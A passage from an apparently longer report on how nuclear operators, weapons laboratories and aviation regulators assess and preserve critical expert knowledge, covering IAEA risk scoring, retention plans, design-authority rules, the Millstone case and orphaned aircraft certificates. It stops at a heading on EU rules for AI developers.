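The individual assessment gives each employee two ratings from 1 to 5. The attrition risk factor measures how soon the person is likely to leave, based on a date they have given or on their age and length of service. The position risk factor measures how hard they would be to replace. Line managers assign it, and the IAEA tells them to consider both the job description and informal duties, such as dealing with a fault that everyone brings to one particular engineer.

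| Rating | Attrition risk factor: expected departure | Position risk factor: difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical knowledge that is unique and undocumented; 3–5 years of training and experience; no ready replacement |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical knowledge, partly documented or partly duplicated at other sites; 2–4 years of focused training and experience |
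| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important knowledge that is documented or that colleagues on site share; recruits can learn it in 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Knowledge covered by clear, current procedures; under a year of training |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common knowledge; recruits are easy to find and need little training |

Managers multiply the two:

total risk factor = attrition risk factor × position risk factor

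The result falls into one of four bands. In the examples below the attrition factor comes first.

| Total | IAEA's name for the band | What managers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | High priority | Act at once, with a dated plan to retain the knowledge and train a replacement | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| 16–19 | Priority | Plan how and when to replace the person, including time working alongside them | 4 × 4 = 16 |
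| 10–15 | High importance | Look ahead to how the organisation will fill the post | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| 1–9 | Important | Recognise what the post does and decide whether it needs a replacement | 1 × 5 = 5 |

Kosilov describes a TVA specialist in electrical cables who was the only person there who could work out why a cable had failed. If his manager gives him a position factor of 5 and he is retiring this year, he scores 25, and the company must start on a retention plan immediately. An engineer who will leave in the third year from now, and whose critical knowledge is partly duplicated at another plant, scores 16. A technician who retires this year, but whose colleagues can do the same work, scores 15.

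Suppose the cable specialist is 40 and has no plans to leave. He scores 5 and drops into the lowest band, alongside people the company could replace within weeks. A technician with a position factor of 2 who expects to leave in the fourth year from now scores 6 and ranks above him. Yet the specialist's knowledge is the same as before, and losing him in an accident would leave the company just as helpless.

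TVA's 2007 results, which Kosilov also presents, show how common this was. The company scored about 11,800 posts and gave 48 of them a position factor of 5. Thirty of those had an attrition factor of 1 and so scored 5, and only nine scored 20 or more. If TVA had written retention plans only for posts in the top band, it would have had no plan for 39 of the 48 people who were hardest to replace.

The IAEA recognises this problem. It tells operators to start with people close to retirement, but says every employee with a position factor of 5 should have a retention plan, because they may also resign, transfer or be promoted. This would have taken little extra work at TVA in 2007. Twelve posts were in the top band, and adding the other 39 with a position factor of 5 would have brought the total to 51 plans, covering fewer than one post in 200. However, managers can easily miss this instruction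 because it comes in a paragraph after the table of bands and contradicts the table.

It also leaves a gap just below the cut-off. TVA had 226 posts with a position factor of 4 and an attrition factor of 1, for a score of 4. The people in these posts had critical knowledge that takes two to four years to learn, but neither the bands nor the extra rule requires a plan for them.

### Problems with the numbers

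The ratings are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A position rated 4 is harder to replace than one rated 2, but the rating does not mean it is twice as hard. An attrition factor of 1 covers both someone who will leave in six years and someone who will stay for 30. The order of the scores therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of arithmetic. If managers added the factors instead, a 4 and a 4 would tie with a 5 and a 3, whereas multiplying them gives 16 and 15, which fall in different bands.

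The bands also separate positions less finely than they appear to. The "priority" band contains only the combination of 4 and 4, because no two whole numbers from 1 to 5 multiply to 17, 18 or 19. Fifteen of the 25 possible combinations fall into the lowest band.

A more practical fault is that the score does not compare the time left before an expert leaves with the time a replacement needs to prepare. An expert with a position factor of 5 who will leave in the fourth year from now scores 15, a level at which managers need only look ahead. But a replacement needs three to five years of training and experience, so if the company has not already chosen one, it may be too late to have that person ready. TVA had six such posts in 2007. It would be better to start preparing a replacement as soon as the time left falls to the training time plus a margin for early departures.

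The position factor depends on managers' judgement, and managers tend to rate their best performers highly, though an excellent engineer may have no knowledge that others lack. TVA's overview of the programme describes "Ron", a systems engineer whose expertise plant managers were afraid of losing. Two or three other engineers turned out to know each of his systems nearly as well. The IAEA recommends that the plant's managers review all the ratings together and lower those that reflect performance rather than unique knowledge.

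These reviews can save a lot of effort. TVA found less knowledge at risk than it had expected. Many of its nuclear engineers knew the same things, while few people understood how river water corrodes pipes, according to Nextgov. But managers can also underestimate the risk. Boyles and colleagues note that some critical steps become so ingrained that the people who perform them may not recognise them as critical. A manager is even less likely to recognise them and would rate such a post too low.

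The IAEA's criteria make the rating harder still, because each level combines several conditions. Knowledge rated 5 should be critical, unique, undocumented and slow to learn. The guide does not explain how to rate an employee whose knowledge is critical and undocumented but can be learned in six months.

### How Eskom changed the method

Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, uses a version of the method at its Koeberg nuclear power station. Eskom's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management* standard, revised in August 2023, draws on the IAEA's guide but corrects several of its faults.

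Eskom's managers rate separately how critical and how unique the knowledge is, then look up the position factor in a grid of the two ratings. The factor is 1 for mission-critical knowledge that any outside recruit would have, and also for unique knowledge that hardly matters. Knowledge must be both very significant and rare to get the highest factor, which is 4 instead of 5. A manager's admiration for a strong performer therefore has less effect on the score, because even someone with critical knowledge will score low if several colleagues share it.

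The total is again the product of the two factors, with a maximum of 20. Eskom requires an interview and a plan to preserve the knowledge for everyone with a total of at least 11 or a position factor of at least 3. The first condition is redundant, because someone with a position factor of 2 can score no more than 10, even if they are about to leave. In effect, Eskom decides who needs a plan by how hard they are to replace, and the retirement date affects only how urgent the plan is.

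At Koeberg, the cable specialist who is not expected to leave would have a position factor of 4 and a total of 4, and he would still get a plan. People at the next level down, whom the IAEA's correction leaves out, would also get one. Eskom has to conduct more interviews as a result, but its managers have much less to do than if every employee needed a plan.

Another clause in the standard makes action optional for anyone with a total of 10 or less. This conflicts with the main rule in the cases the rule was meant to catch, such as the cable specialist's, and a busy manager could cite it as a reason to do nothing.

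Eskom applies the assessment to outside suppliers as well as its own staff. It tells managers to include knowledge-transfer requirements in the technical specifications for purchases, and to consider contracts and intellectual property. This matters to successors because a supplier may know more about a piece of equipment than anyone on site. Each department must also keep a register of all its staff, with their scores and the progress of their plans, and update it every year.

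### Departures that nobody scheduled

A plan built around retirement dates works only if people leave roughly when expected. In 2025, many employees of US government technical agencies left earlier than such a plan would assume. NASA said in July that about 3,900 employees had accepted offers to resign in return for a period of paid leave. It expected its workforce to shrink from about 18,000 to 14,000. By the summer, according to press reports, about 200 people had left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.

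NNSA's losses were smaller but more abrupt. In February 2025 the Department of Energy dismissed NNSA employees who were still on probation. Press reports put the number at up to 350, while the department said it was fewer than 50. NNSA withdrew most of the dismissals within days but struggled to reach some employees because they had lost access to their work email.

The attrition factor would have given no warning of this. At the start of 2025, a NASA engineer with a position factor of 4 who expected to retire in 2035 would have had an attrition factor of 1 and a total of 4. On the day the engineer accepted the offer, the total would have risen to 20. NASA would then have had months to pass on knowledge that takes years to learn. An annual assessment might not have recorded the change until the engineer had left.

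Most probationary employees, by contrast, are recent recruits. They would usually have low position factors, and an organisation that dismisses them loses little critical knowledge at first. But older colleagues are supposed to pass on what they know to these recruits, so dismissing the recruits makes the organisation's experts harder to replace. The score does not reflect this unless managers revise the experts' ratings.

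Large cuts also make the position factor less reliable. Ron got a low rating because other engineers knew his systems, which was reasonable as long as people left one at a time. If TVA had offered Ron and those engineers money to resign in the same month, it could have lost the knowledge completely, even though none of them was irreplaceable. Eskom's standard comes closest to dealing with this. Under it, managers of staff with totals from 4 to 10 are to consider whether losing several of them would raise the risk, and to make plans if so.

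Retirement dates are even less useful when the whole organisation fails or is removed against its will. They would also be of little use at AI companies, whose researchers can leave for a competitor decades before they retire. In all these cases the position factor is the better guide, since it measures what the organisation would lose whatever the reason for the departure. A successor could also use a list of the people with the highest position factors to decide whom to try to hire first. But the incumbent's managers assign the ratings and keep the register, so the list is another document to copy in advance.

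## Passing knowledge on before people leave

Once managers have ranked a post as high risk, they must either pass on what its holder knows or arrange to do without that knowledge. The IAEA lists 19 methods, from exit interviews to apprenticeships, and most need the expert's help. Thorough methods can take years, but quicker ones miss much of what the expert knows.

### The main methods

A structured interview suits implicit knowledge, because the expert can explain it when asked. The IAEA recommends a trained interviewer, or elicitor, who covers the expert's work in two rounds. In the first, the expert only lists what a newcomer would need to know, such as equipment, suppliers, useful contacts and past mistakes, and notes how important each item is, who else knows it and how long it takes to learn. In the second, the elicitor asks for the details. The questions deliberately cover the same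 ground several times. Among other things, the elicitor asks what the expert would tell a replacement if they had only one day left, and which odd sounds or readings seem like faults but are routine.

Interviews take far less of an expert's time than mentoring, but they miss steps that the expert does not realise are important or cannot put into words. The IAEA also provides a shorter form that departing employees fill in alone. If an employee has died or been dismissed for misconduct, their supervisor fills it in instead. The supervisor will have little to write about the knowledge that only the employee had, which is what the company most needs.

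A successor can also shadow the expert, watching them work and asking about each decision. Over weeks or months this passes on routine judgement and some tacit knowledge, but it works badly for rare events, because a successor could follow an engineer for six months without seeing the fault that the plant needs that engineer to handle. Simulator training can cover some of these faults, but only those the simulator's programmers thought of.

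In mentoring, the learner does the work and the expert corrects it. This is the best way to pass on tacit knowledge, and it can take several years. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, uses mentoring and masterclasses for the skilled workers who make its specialised equipment, because it cannot preserve their skills in documents. But mentoring leaves no record for others to consult. If the learner resigns, the company loses the knowledge that was passed on, so the IAEA advises operators to consider also using a method that records it.

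An expert can mentor a successor only if the employer appoints one before the expert leaves. This overlap lets the successor make real decisions while help is still available. It means paying a second salary, so managers are tempted to cut it short. It also achieves little if colleagues keep taking their questions to the expert. An employer who appoints a successor too late for an overlap can rehire the retired expert as a consultant, if the expert is still well and willing.

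Written procedures, databases and videos can pass explicit knowledge to people who join decades later. A video can show a physical task better than a description can. A recording may take only a few hours to make, but someone has to index it and keep it current for as long as the plant runs. Archives also fail when people cannot find what they need. The Czech electricity company ČEZ concluded that its staff get frustrated if a search takes more than three clicks.

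Sometimes an operator can redesign a job so that nobody needs the expert's knowledge. A plant that replaces a custom-built instrument with a standard one no longer depends on the only person who can repair the old one. The redesign may take months or years of engineering, and it can fail if nobody understands what the old equipment did. The modernised Fogbank process failed because it removed an impurity that nobody knew was important. The best time to redesign a job is therefore while the expert is still there to check the result.

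Skills can also fade in people who stay, and the remedy is real work. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, argues that the United States must periodically exercise all its skills in designing, engineering and producing warheads, and that studies have consistently reached this conclusion. The institute wants a more capable nuclear weapons industry, so it has a reason to favour new warhead projects. But experience with Astute submarines and Lockheed's airliners also suggests that skills decline without steady work. Practice has to continue indefinitely, is expensive, and preserves only the skills that people use, so a design exercise would not maintain the production skills of staff from a closed factory.

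### A retention plan at Sequoyah

The IAEA's 2017 report includes a plan from Sequoyah, a TVA nuclear plant in Tennessee, for a mechanical engineer it calls John Q. Smith. Smith was an expert in piping analysis, which includes working out what would happen if a pipe broke. He did his analysis with T-Pipe, a program no other plant used. He was due to leave soon and scored 20, just enough for the top band.

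In the IAEA's process, an interview usually comes first, to establish what knowledge is at risk. The plan for Smith begins by describing that risk. A graduate engineer could become proficient with T-Pipe in about six months, but would need two years of on-the-job training to answer urgent questions quickly. Smith was almost the only person who knew the program, but a colleague, Frank Jones, was already learning it, another, Jane Franks, knew something about it, and two people at head office had used it in the past.

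Smith's supervisor combined several methods and gave most of the tasks a deadline:

| Task | Who was responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a replacement (Jones, with Franks as backup) | Deputy supervisor | December 2004 |
| Make mentoring part of the supervisor's performance review | Section manager and supervisor | December 2004 |
| Compile a reference library on piping analysis | Smith, with his replacement | July 2005 |
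| Recruit an additional engineer | Section manager | July 2005 |
| Attend an outside course on piping analysis and engineering codes | Replacement | September 2005 |
| Complete formal qualification | Replacement | September 2005 |
| Learn T-Pipe and Sequoyah's own procedures on the job | Smith, his supervisor and the replacement | Ongoing |

The supervisor finished the plan on 6 November 2004. Smith and the human resources manager reviewed it on 10 November, and the site's vice president reviewed it on 15 November. Involving Smith was sensible because he knew best whether the list was complete and would have to compile the library and help train his replacement.

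The timetable was tight. Jones would qualify about ten months after the vice president's review, but by the plan's estimate he needed two years of practice to handle urgent questions. Smith's attrition rating meant he might leave within weeks, or by the end of the next fiscal year at the latest. Even with his head start, Jones could still have been fully qualified but too slow to handle an emergency.

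The supervisor also left out the option of redesigning the job. Sequoyah was at risk because it used a program that nobody else used, so it could have switched to one that engineers elsewhere already knew. This might have been expensive, since someone would have had to check the new program's results against the old one's, but Smith was the ideal person to do that before he left. The managers signed off only on the plan, and nobody had to certify at the end that Jones could do the work without Smith.

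### Why experts hold back

The Sequoyah plan would have failed if Smith had not wanted to teach Jones. The IAEA, drawing on a guide from the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, lists several reasons why experts keep knowledge to themselves. Some regard it as their intellectual property. Others feel isolated from the company, or fear losing their status or job once somebody else can do their work. Some think they know nothing worth sharing, and a good interviewer is more likely than a bonus to draw out what they know.

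Experts often have good reason to fear losing their jobs if they share what they know. An employer can more easily dismiss an expert, or refuse them a pay rise, once a colleague has learned the same skills. Someone about to retire has less to lose, unless they hope to come back as a consultant. If a company regularly rehires retired experts at high fees, its staff will notice that those who taught their successors well are not rehired. The company could counter this by paying experts a bonus before they leave, once their successor has done the job unaided.

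Operators have tried various incentives. ČEZ offers its experts language lessons, foreign conferences, extra health care and money, and holds an annual contest for the best report on a lesson learned. Palo Verde rewarded all its employees according to the station's performance. Under this scheme, experts have less to lose by helping a colleague, but one person's teaching has little effect on the whole station's results. The Kozloduy plant in Bulgaria decided it needed no extra incentives because its staff already shared knowledge willingly.

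Atomenergomash, Rosatom's engineering division, found that its experts had little motivation to prepare their replacements. It offered them a special pension scheme, performance-related pay and the chance to create their own courses. It also assessed the potential successors' loyalty, partly with a test. Employers have good reason to worry that trainees will take expensive training to a competitor, but concentrating critical knowledge in people chosen for their loyalty to the company is risky if the company may one day have to be replaced.

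The incumbent organisation provides all these rewards, and could also reward silence if it did not want to be replaced. Job rotation and cross-training are more robust because they prevent one person from monopolising the knowledge. If an expert has shared a task with two colleagues for years, those colleagues already know most of what the expert could withhold.

### The IAEA's programme

In 2002 the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, adopted a resolution on strengthening the agency's work in nuclear science and technology, and the agency used it as the basis for its nuclear knowledge management programme. It has since published guides on risk assessment, preservation methods and online knowledge portals, and it sends experts on assist visits to operators. During a visit to the South Ukraine plant, the experts met senior managers, and the participants concluded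 that knowledge management urgently needed support from senior management.

The agency also teaches its methods at a school it runs with the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste. According to the programme (ICTP, 2025), one day of the 2025 school included an hour on the theory of risk assessment and another on its practice, followed by staff roles, a Russian case study, competence mapping and motivation. A course like this can teach managers how to find critical knowledge, but they still have to get that knowledge from their own plants.

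Another IAEA project preserves research on fast reactors, which can produce more fuel than they use. The United States, Britain and France closed fast reactors in the 1990s, so their engineers could no longer learn by working on them. The IAEA collects and organises the surviving data and reports for countries that may want to build such reactors again. This protects explicit knowledge, but a team relying on it alone would have to rediscover much of the practical skill.

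Operators are free to ignore all of this guidance. The 2017 report presents its advice as expert opinion, not as a recommendation agreed by member states. Even the agency's safety standards, which are written like regulations, bind only its own programmes unless a country adopts them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty, does oblige its members to ensure that nuclear plants have enough qualified staff throughout their lives, but it lets members decide how. National regulators can go further. Britain's ONR, for example, can refuse a licence to a company that lacks a capable organisation. A plant's knowledge retention plan is usually company policy, which the company can drop.

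### What five operators measured

The IAEA's 2017 report contains case studies by five operators. They usefully describe how each programme worked, but they are self-reported, and none compares its results with those of a similar group that had no programme.

| Operator | What it counted | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| ČEZ, Czech Republic | About 80 people with unique knowledge at each of two plants | Its own judgement that rewards encouraged sharing |
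| Rosatom, Russia | Over 300 experts and nine multimedia courses at research institutes; nearly 160 experts and over 100 successors at Atomenergomash | Its own judgement that staff became more willing to share knowledge |
| Palo Verde, United States | 10 high-risk employees in 2009, 36 in 2010 and 20 in 2013 | An "excellent" rating from an industry body |
| South Ukraine | 30 key experts among about 1,275 staff in three departments | Approval from the departments' managers |
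| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | 58 people who needed action among 225 checked | None |

Palo Verde has the best evidence, because its rating came from outside the company. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US operators set up to inspect one another, rated the station "excellent" after improvements between 2008 and 2013. But the station started its programme when it was performing poorly and under pressure from its regulator, so it had many reasons to improve. The number of high-risk employees is not very informative either. It more than tripled in the second year, probably because managers had become better at spotting them.

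Other figures can improve even as knowledge is lost. One aim of the Atomenergomash project was to reduce the average age of staff. At one of its companies, the average age of line managers fell from 55 to 47.5 between 2009 and 2012, but it could have fallen whether or not the older managers had prepared their successors before leaving.

The South Ukraine pilot produced a more useful result. The plant found that its control-room and other operating staff were a smaller problem than expected, because they had clear procedures, systematic training and reserve staff. Technical support departments, such as electrical maintenance, depended much more on individual experts and had fewer clear procedures. An operator with a limited budget could reasonably start its interviews in those departments. The managers involved were convinced, but by the time of the report the plant had not made the assessment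 a regular part of its management system.

The IAEA suggests that a programme might count as successful if the operator carries out more than 80% of its retention plans. By this measure, the Sequoyah plan would count as successful if Jones took his course and Smith filled his library, even if Jones still could not answer an urgent question. TVA's Inspector General independently checked the company's programme in 2006 and could not always tell whether departments had even acted on their plans.

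A randomised trial would be difficult because irreplaceable experts are rare and serious failures are even rarer. But an operator could give each successor a difficult fault from the plant's history and see whether they can solve it without the expert. It could also compare how long new staff take to qualify with and without a retention plan.

### The weapons laboratories after nuclear testing

The US nuclear weapons laboratories had a harder problem because nuclear testing, the work through which their experts had trained newcomers, stopped in 1992. Ron Cosimi, a former test director at Los Alamos, said in a Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine (2026) that knowledge used to go "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". He said scientists had been too busy during the testing years to think about preserving it.

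In December 1993, the independent board that oversees safety at US defence nuclear sites recommended action to maintain access to weapons expertise. The correspondence listed in the Department of Energy's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise* shows that the department acted slowly. It replied within two months but took until February 1996 to produce an implementation plan, and the board did not close the matter until April 1999. Over those five years, more of the people who had worked on nuclear tests reached retirement.

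Congress meanwhile set up a commission under Henry Chiles, a retired admiral, to plan how to recruit and retain the scientists, engineers and technicians the weapons programme would need without testing. Its eight members included the physicist Sidney Drell and Larry Welch, a former head of the Air Force's Strategic Air Command. The recommendations in the Chiles Commission's *Report of the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise* (1999) were unanimous.

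Their plan did not quickly solve the problem. Two years later, the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) told the Senate that the weapons complex had "deep morale and personnel problems" and growing deficiencies in production. The Pentagon later asked Chiles to lead a new task force to build on his first report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Preserving a Nuclear Workforce*. The magazine reported that in 2008 the task force found fault with every organisation involved, including Congress, and made 23 major recommendations, including an exchange programme to keep the remaining experts in the field. This second inquiry also covered the armed forces, so its findings do not directly show whether the laboratories had followed his first report.

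Los Alamos now uses most of the methods on the IAEA's list. A team set up about eight years ago has recorded more than 100 videos, about one a month, of experts explaining their work and their decisions. Because staff volunteer, the team may miss the experts who are least willing to share. Nuclear weapons designers can also take a three-year course, which has 10 to 15 students and takes up to 20 hours a week. Even so, according to one of the laboratory's physicists, it takes five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design physics, which is longer than any departing expert's notice period.

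The laboratory is also designing a real warhead again, the submarine-launched W93, which it describes as the first new US nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years. The W93 team records the reasons for its decisions as it makes them, so that the designers of the next warhead will not have to reconstruct them. It has also gathered the essential information for new members in one place, which the laboratory estimates saves each of them 55 hours of searching. That saving is useful, but it does not show how well they can design a warhead.

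The design team can draw on the National Security Research Center, an archive that Los Alamos established in 2019. It holds tens of millions of items, including material from the Manhattan Project. Staff estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the documents by hand. They now use AI models to summarise and index them, and a chatbot called Terrier searches more than two million. Terrier answers questions with results from the relevant documents rather than a general reply, so designers can check the source. Older scanning software often misread documents and filed them under the wrong terms, so staff have had to scan and index them again.

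The archive's most useful holdings include records from Rocky Flats, a closed Colorado factory that made thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The factory's staff documented every process in detail, according to the head of Los Alamos's data division, and the laboratory uses their records now that it makes pits itself.

Scientists can also use old records to answer questions that the people who made them never asked. *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) describes how Los Alamos scientists used the archives to write 35 papers on early fusion research, of which 14 are unclassified. Two of them concern the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because the designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Later scientists can use measurements from the test to work out what the designers missed,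 whereas interviews with the designers before the test would have preserved their mistake.

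## Records and documents that the law requires

Los Alamos can draw on records from Rocky Flats because the factory's staff wrote down what they did. An operator that expects to stay has little reason to write things down for a replacement, so legislators and regulators make some records compulsory. Their main aim is to check on the current operator, and records that satisfy an inspector may not help a successor much.

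Successors need records of why the designers made their choices, as well as what they built. The IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide to rebuilding lost design records, describes a plant that replaced the switching equipment for its emergency cooling. The contractor's engineers asked only for parts that matched the old ones in form, fit and function. Nobody checked how fast the new parts switched. The changeover from normal to emergency power took over 140 milliseconds instead of 100, and the equipment failed its start-up test. The manufacturer could have matched the original timing, at extra cost, if anyone had told it the timing mattered.

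The record must also match the system as it is now. At another plant described in the IAEA's guide, builders left a temporary bulkhead lying inside a duct that would carry steam away in an accident. The designers had assumed the duct would be empty, so engineers had to recalculate whether enough steam could still get through. A successor with only the original drawings would not have known to redo the calculation.

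Finally, someone other than the incumbent must hold a copy of the records. The IAEA warns that often only the equipment's manufacturer has the calculations and test data behind a design, and that it may have no financial reason to help once its contract ends. An incumbent about to lose its position has even less reason to help.

### The design authority

The IAEA's standard on leadership and management for safety, GSR Part 2, requires an organisation to manage its knowledge and information as a resource, alongside its staff, suppliers and money. The requirement is too general for a successor to rely on, because an operator could comply with a well-run database that only its own staff understand.

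The IAEA's *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), usually called INSAG-19, makes the operator's design authority responsible for a nuclear plant's design as a whole. It does so because many companies design parts of the plant, and some will disappear during the decades it operates. A later IAEA standard, quoted in the World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets*, also requires "a formally designated entity" with this responsibility.

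ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), which British inspectors use, lists what the design authority must know: the reasons for the design, the research behind it, the assumptions at each step, the operating limits, and the calculations, which the authority must be able to reproduce if necessary. The authority must report to the company's board and be independent of the people who run the plant. It can reject proposed changes and recommend that the plant stop operating. Inspectors check that the drawings are up to date and that the company has recorded what key individuals know informally. They also look for succession plans wherever the company has only one specialist in a field.

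Few operators can hold all this knowledge themselves. ONR lets them contract some of it out to "responsible designers", often the companies that designed the plant. It expects operators to rely mainly on these contracts for the ability to reproduce calculations. The operator must still know enough to understand the contractor's work, and must plan for the contractor's insolvency or takeover.

A good design authority therefore meets the first two criteria, but the third is a problem because the authority is part of the incumbent. In a friendly handover such as Hunterston B's, the successor can take on the authority's staff and files together. But an incumbent that wanted to stay would try hardest to keep these people.

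Britain has a different arrangement for submarine reactors and nuclear warheads. According to ONR, a central body under contract to the Ministry of Defence acts as design authority for several sites, and each site's operator has to cooperate with it. The ministry could therefore replace a site operator without losing knowledge of the design. But the people who run the site depend on an outside body to tell them which changes are safe, and the central body may itself need to be replaced one day.

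### A safety report that has to stay current

Every applicant for a licence to operate a US nuclear plant submits a final safety analysis report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps its own copy. The report describes the plant, its operating limits and the analyses that show it is safe. For years afterwards, operators sent in changes as separate supplements and amendments, so nobody had a single accurate version. Five of the oldest plants had no comparable document.

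NRC's *Periodic Updating of Final Safety Analysis Reports* (1980) first required operators to keep their final safety analysis reports current. Of the 31 commenters on the draft, 17 supported it and 11 opposed it. The current text of the rule, 10 CFR 50.71(e), is in *Maintenance of records, making of reports* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. An operator must file replacement pages that cover every change to the plant or procedures described in the report, along with any new safety analyses. A company officer must certify that the pages are accurate. The company must keep the updated report until the NRC terminates its licence, and must continue updating it after the reactor closes permanently.

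The NRC's copy may still be up to 30 months out of date, because operators can leave up to 24 months between updates and each update can omit changes from the six months before it. The staff may review the new pages, but the NRC said in 1980 that it would not formally approve them and would accept them as the operator's position at the time. Operators also did not have to do new analysis just for the update. So although the rule puts a copy beyond the incumbent's control, the NRC depends on the incumbent to keep that copy accurate.

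The updates may soon become more important. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let operators make more low-risk changes without prior approval, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal would also let them replace some analytical methods described in the safety report without prior approval, if they used an approved procedure to check the new ones. If the NRC adopts the proposal, its staff will review fewer changes in advance and will have to rely more on what operators report afterwards.

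### Millstone

The best-known case of documents that no longer matched a plant is Millstone, a three-reactor station on the Connecticut coast operated by Northeast Utilities. The safety report for Unit 1 assumed that in a normal refuelling, workers would move about a third of the fuel from the reactor to a cooling pool. For roughly 20 years they routinely moved all of it, which put more heat into the pool than the analysis allowed for. They also sometimes started 65 hours after shutting the reactor down, when they should have let the fuel cool for 250 hours.

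George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company, noticed the discrepancy in 1992 and spent more than a year trying to get his managers to act on it. In August 1995 he and a campaign group petitioned the NRC. Some NRC staff had known about the practice and had not objected. Unit 1 shut down to refuel that November, and in December the NRC told the company to show that the reactor complied with its licence before restarting it.

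Early in 1996, the company's own investigation found that other parts of the safety report were also wrong and that its other reactors might have the same problem. *Time* magazine put Galatis on its cover in March. By the end of that month, Units 2 and 3 had also shut down, after engineers found safety equipment that might not work as intended. In August, the NRC ordered the company to hire an independent team to check that it had made the plant and its documents match again. The commissioners themselves would decide whether each reactor could restart.

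Unit 3 restarted in July 1998, after more than two years offline, and Unit 2 in May 1999, after more than three. Unit 1 never reopened. The shutdown cost Northeast Utilities more than $1 billion, mainly for repairs and replacement electricity. The NRC's $2.1 million fine in 1997 was small by comparison, though it was the agency's largest at the time. In 1999 the company also pleaded guilty to federal offences and agreed to pay $10 million, but these offences concerned water pollution and false statements about the training of its reactor operators.

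Bad records were only part of the reason for the billion-dollar cost. Some of the equipment was faulty, and managers had punished employees who raised safety concerns. The NRC made the company deal with these problems too before it could restart.

In October 1996 the NRC wrote to every operator of a US power reactor. It gave them 120 days to explain, under oath, how they controlled changes to the design, why they were confident that their procedures and equipment matched it, and how they found and corrected discrepancies. In the same month the NRC announced that for two years it would generally not fine operators for errors in their safety reports that they found and corrected themselves. This was sensible, since an operator that expects a fine for every discrepancy has a reason not to look for them. But an operator's confidence was weak evidence that its plant matched the design, because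 Northeast Utilities had been confident too.

Millstone's safety report met the third criterion throughout, because the NRC had a copy that the company could not withhold. This did not help, because for years nobody compared the report with what workers did at the pool. Somebody who took over Unit 1 in 1990 and followed the report exactly would have refuelled it safely. The danger was that they would keep the existing staff and assume that the report described how those staff worked.

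Repairing such records later is difficult. The IAEA reports that operators have been discovering gaps in their design information since the 1980s, often while planning a major change to the plant. It advises them to set up a dedicated team, test the method on a pilot and limit the scope. It warns that any attempt at a "complete" reconstruction will probably fail, and reports that some operators abandoned theirs because they had underestimated the work. Northeast Utilities had its own engineers and two years in which it could work on the records without also having to produce electricity. A successor that inherited the same records from a hostile incumbent would have the plant, but not the engineers or the two years.

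### Aircraft whose manufacturer has gone

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design, issued in the United States by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The approved type design consists of the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft, the materials and manufacturing processes that its strength depends on, and the limits on how long critical parts may stay in service. The certificate's holder must report dangerous defects, design a correction if the FAA requires one, and, for most modern types, give owners maintenance instructions. Aviation regulators have had to deal with certificate holders that no longer exist.

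These maintenance instructions are unusually useful to a successor. The manufacturer writes them for people outside the company, and mechanics at hundreds of airlines and repair shops follow them every day, so someone is likely to notice if a step is missing or wrong. The type design gets less outside scrutiny and mostly describes the aircraft. The reasons for the design are in stress calculations and test reports, many of which stay with the manufacturer.

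A holder can sell its certificate, and a willing sale can work well. De Havilland Canada and its successor stopped making the Twin Otter, a small propeller aircraft, in 1988. Viking Air, a company in British Columbia, bought the certificate in 2006 and delivered its first new Twin Otter in 2010, about 22 years after production stopped. That gap was longer than the one that caused NNSA so much trouble. Viking had the design data, but it had also made parts for two older de Havilland aircraft, the Beaver and the Otter, since the 1980s. It had taken over parts and support for the Twin Otter in 2005, when hundreds were still flying. The case shows that records can help a company restart production after a long gap, but not that records alone would have been enough.

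If a certificate's holder disappears without selling it, the FAA does not automatically ground the aircraft, and owners can keep flying with the instructions they have. The FAA can still order a repair when it learns of an unsafe condition, but there is no manufacturer to design it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. It classes an aircraft as an orphan if the certificate's holder has ceased to exist or no longer meets its obligations, and an orphan cannot have an ordinary certificate of airworthiness. If EASA has enough information, it can write special specifications for the type, and the owner can then apply for a restricted certificate. Otherwise the owner may have to rely on a permit to fly, which usually carries tighter conditions.

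Regulators do not always release the design records they hold. In 1997 Greg Herrick, who was restoring a 1930s Fairchild F-45, asked the FAA for its copy of the plans. A company that had inherited Fairchild's rights objected, the FAA refused to release the plans because they were trade secrets, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. Since 2012, US law has allowed the FAA to give design data to someone who wants to keep an aircraft airworthy or improve it, without the owner's consent. The design's certificate must normally have been inactive for at least three years, the FAA must have tried and failed to find its owner, and the release must improve safety.

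This law comes closest to giving a successor what it needs, because the data are already outside the incumbent's control and someone has the power to hand them over. But it applies only when the incumbent has vanished, so it would not have helped Herrick, because the owner of the F-45's rights was easy to find and refused to cooperate.

A certificate holder that remains in business can also end an aircraft's service by withdrawing support. Airbus, which was responsible for supporting Concorde, decided in 2003 to stop. British Airways and Air France retired their fleets that year. Richard Branson offered to buy British Airways' aircraft for his own airline, but British Airways would not sell, and he would have struggled to keep them certified without Airbus.

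### What the EU requires of AI developers

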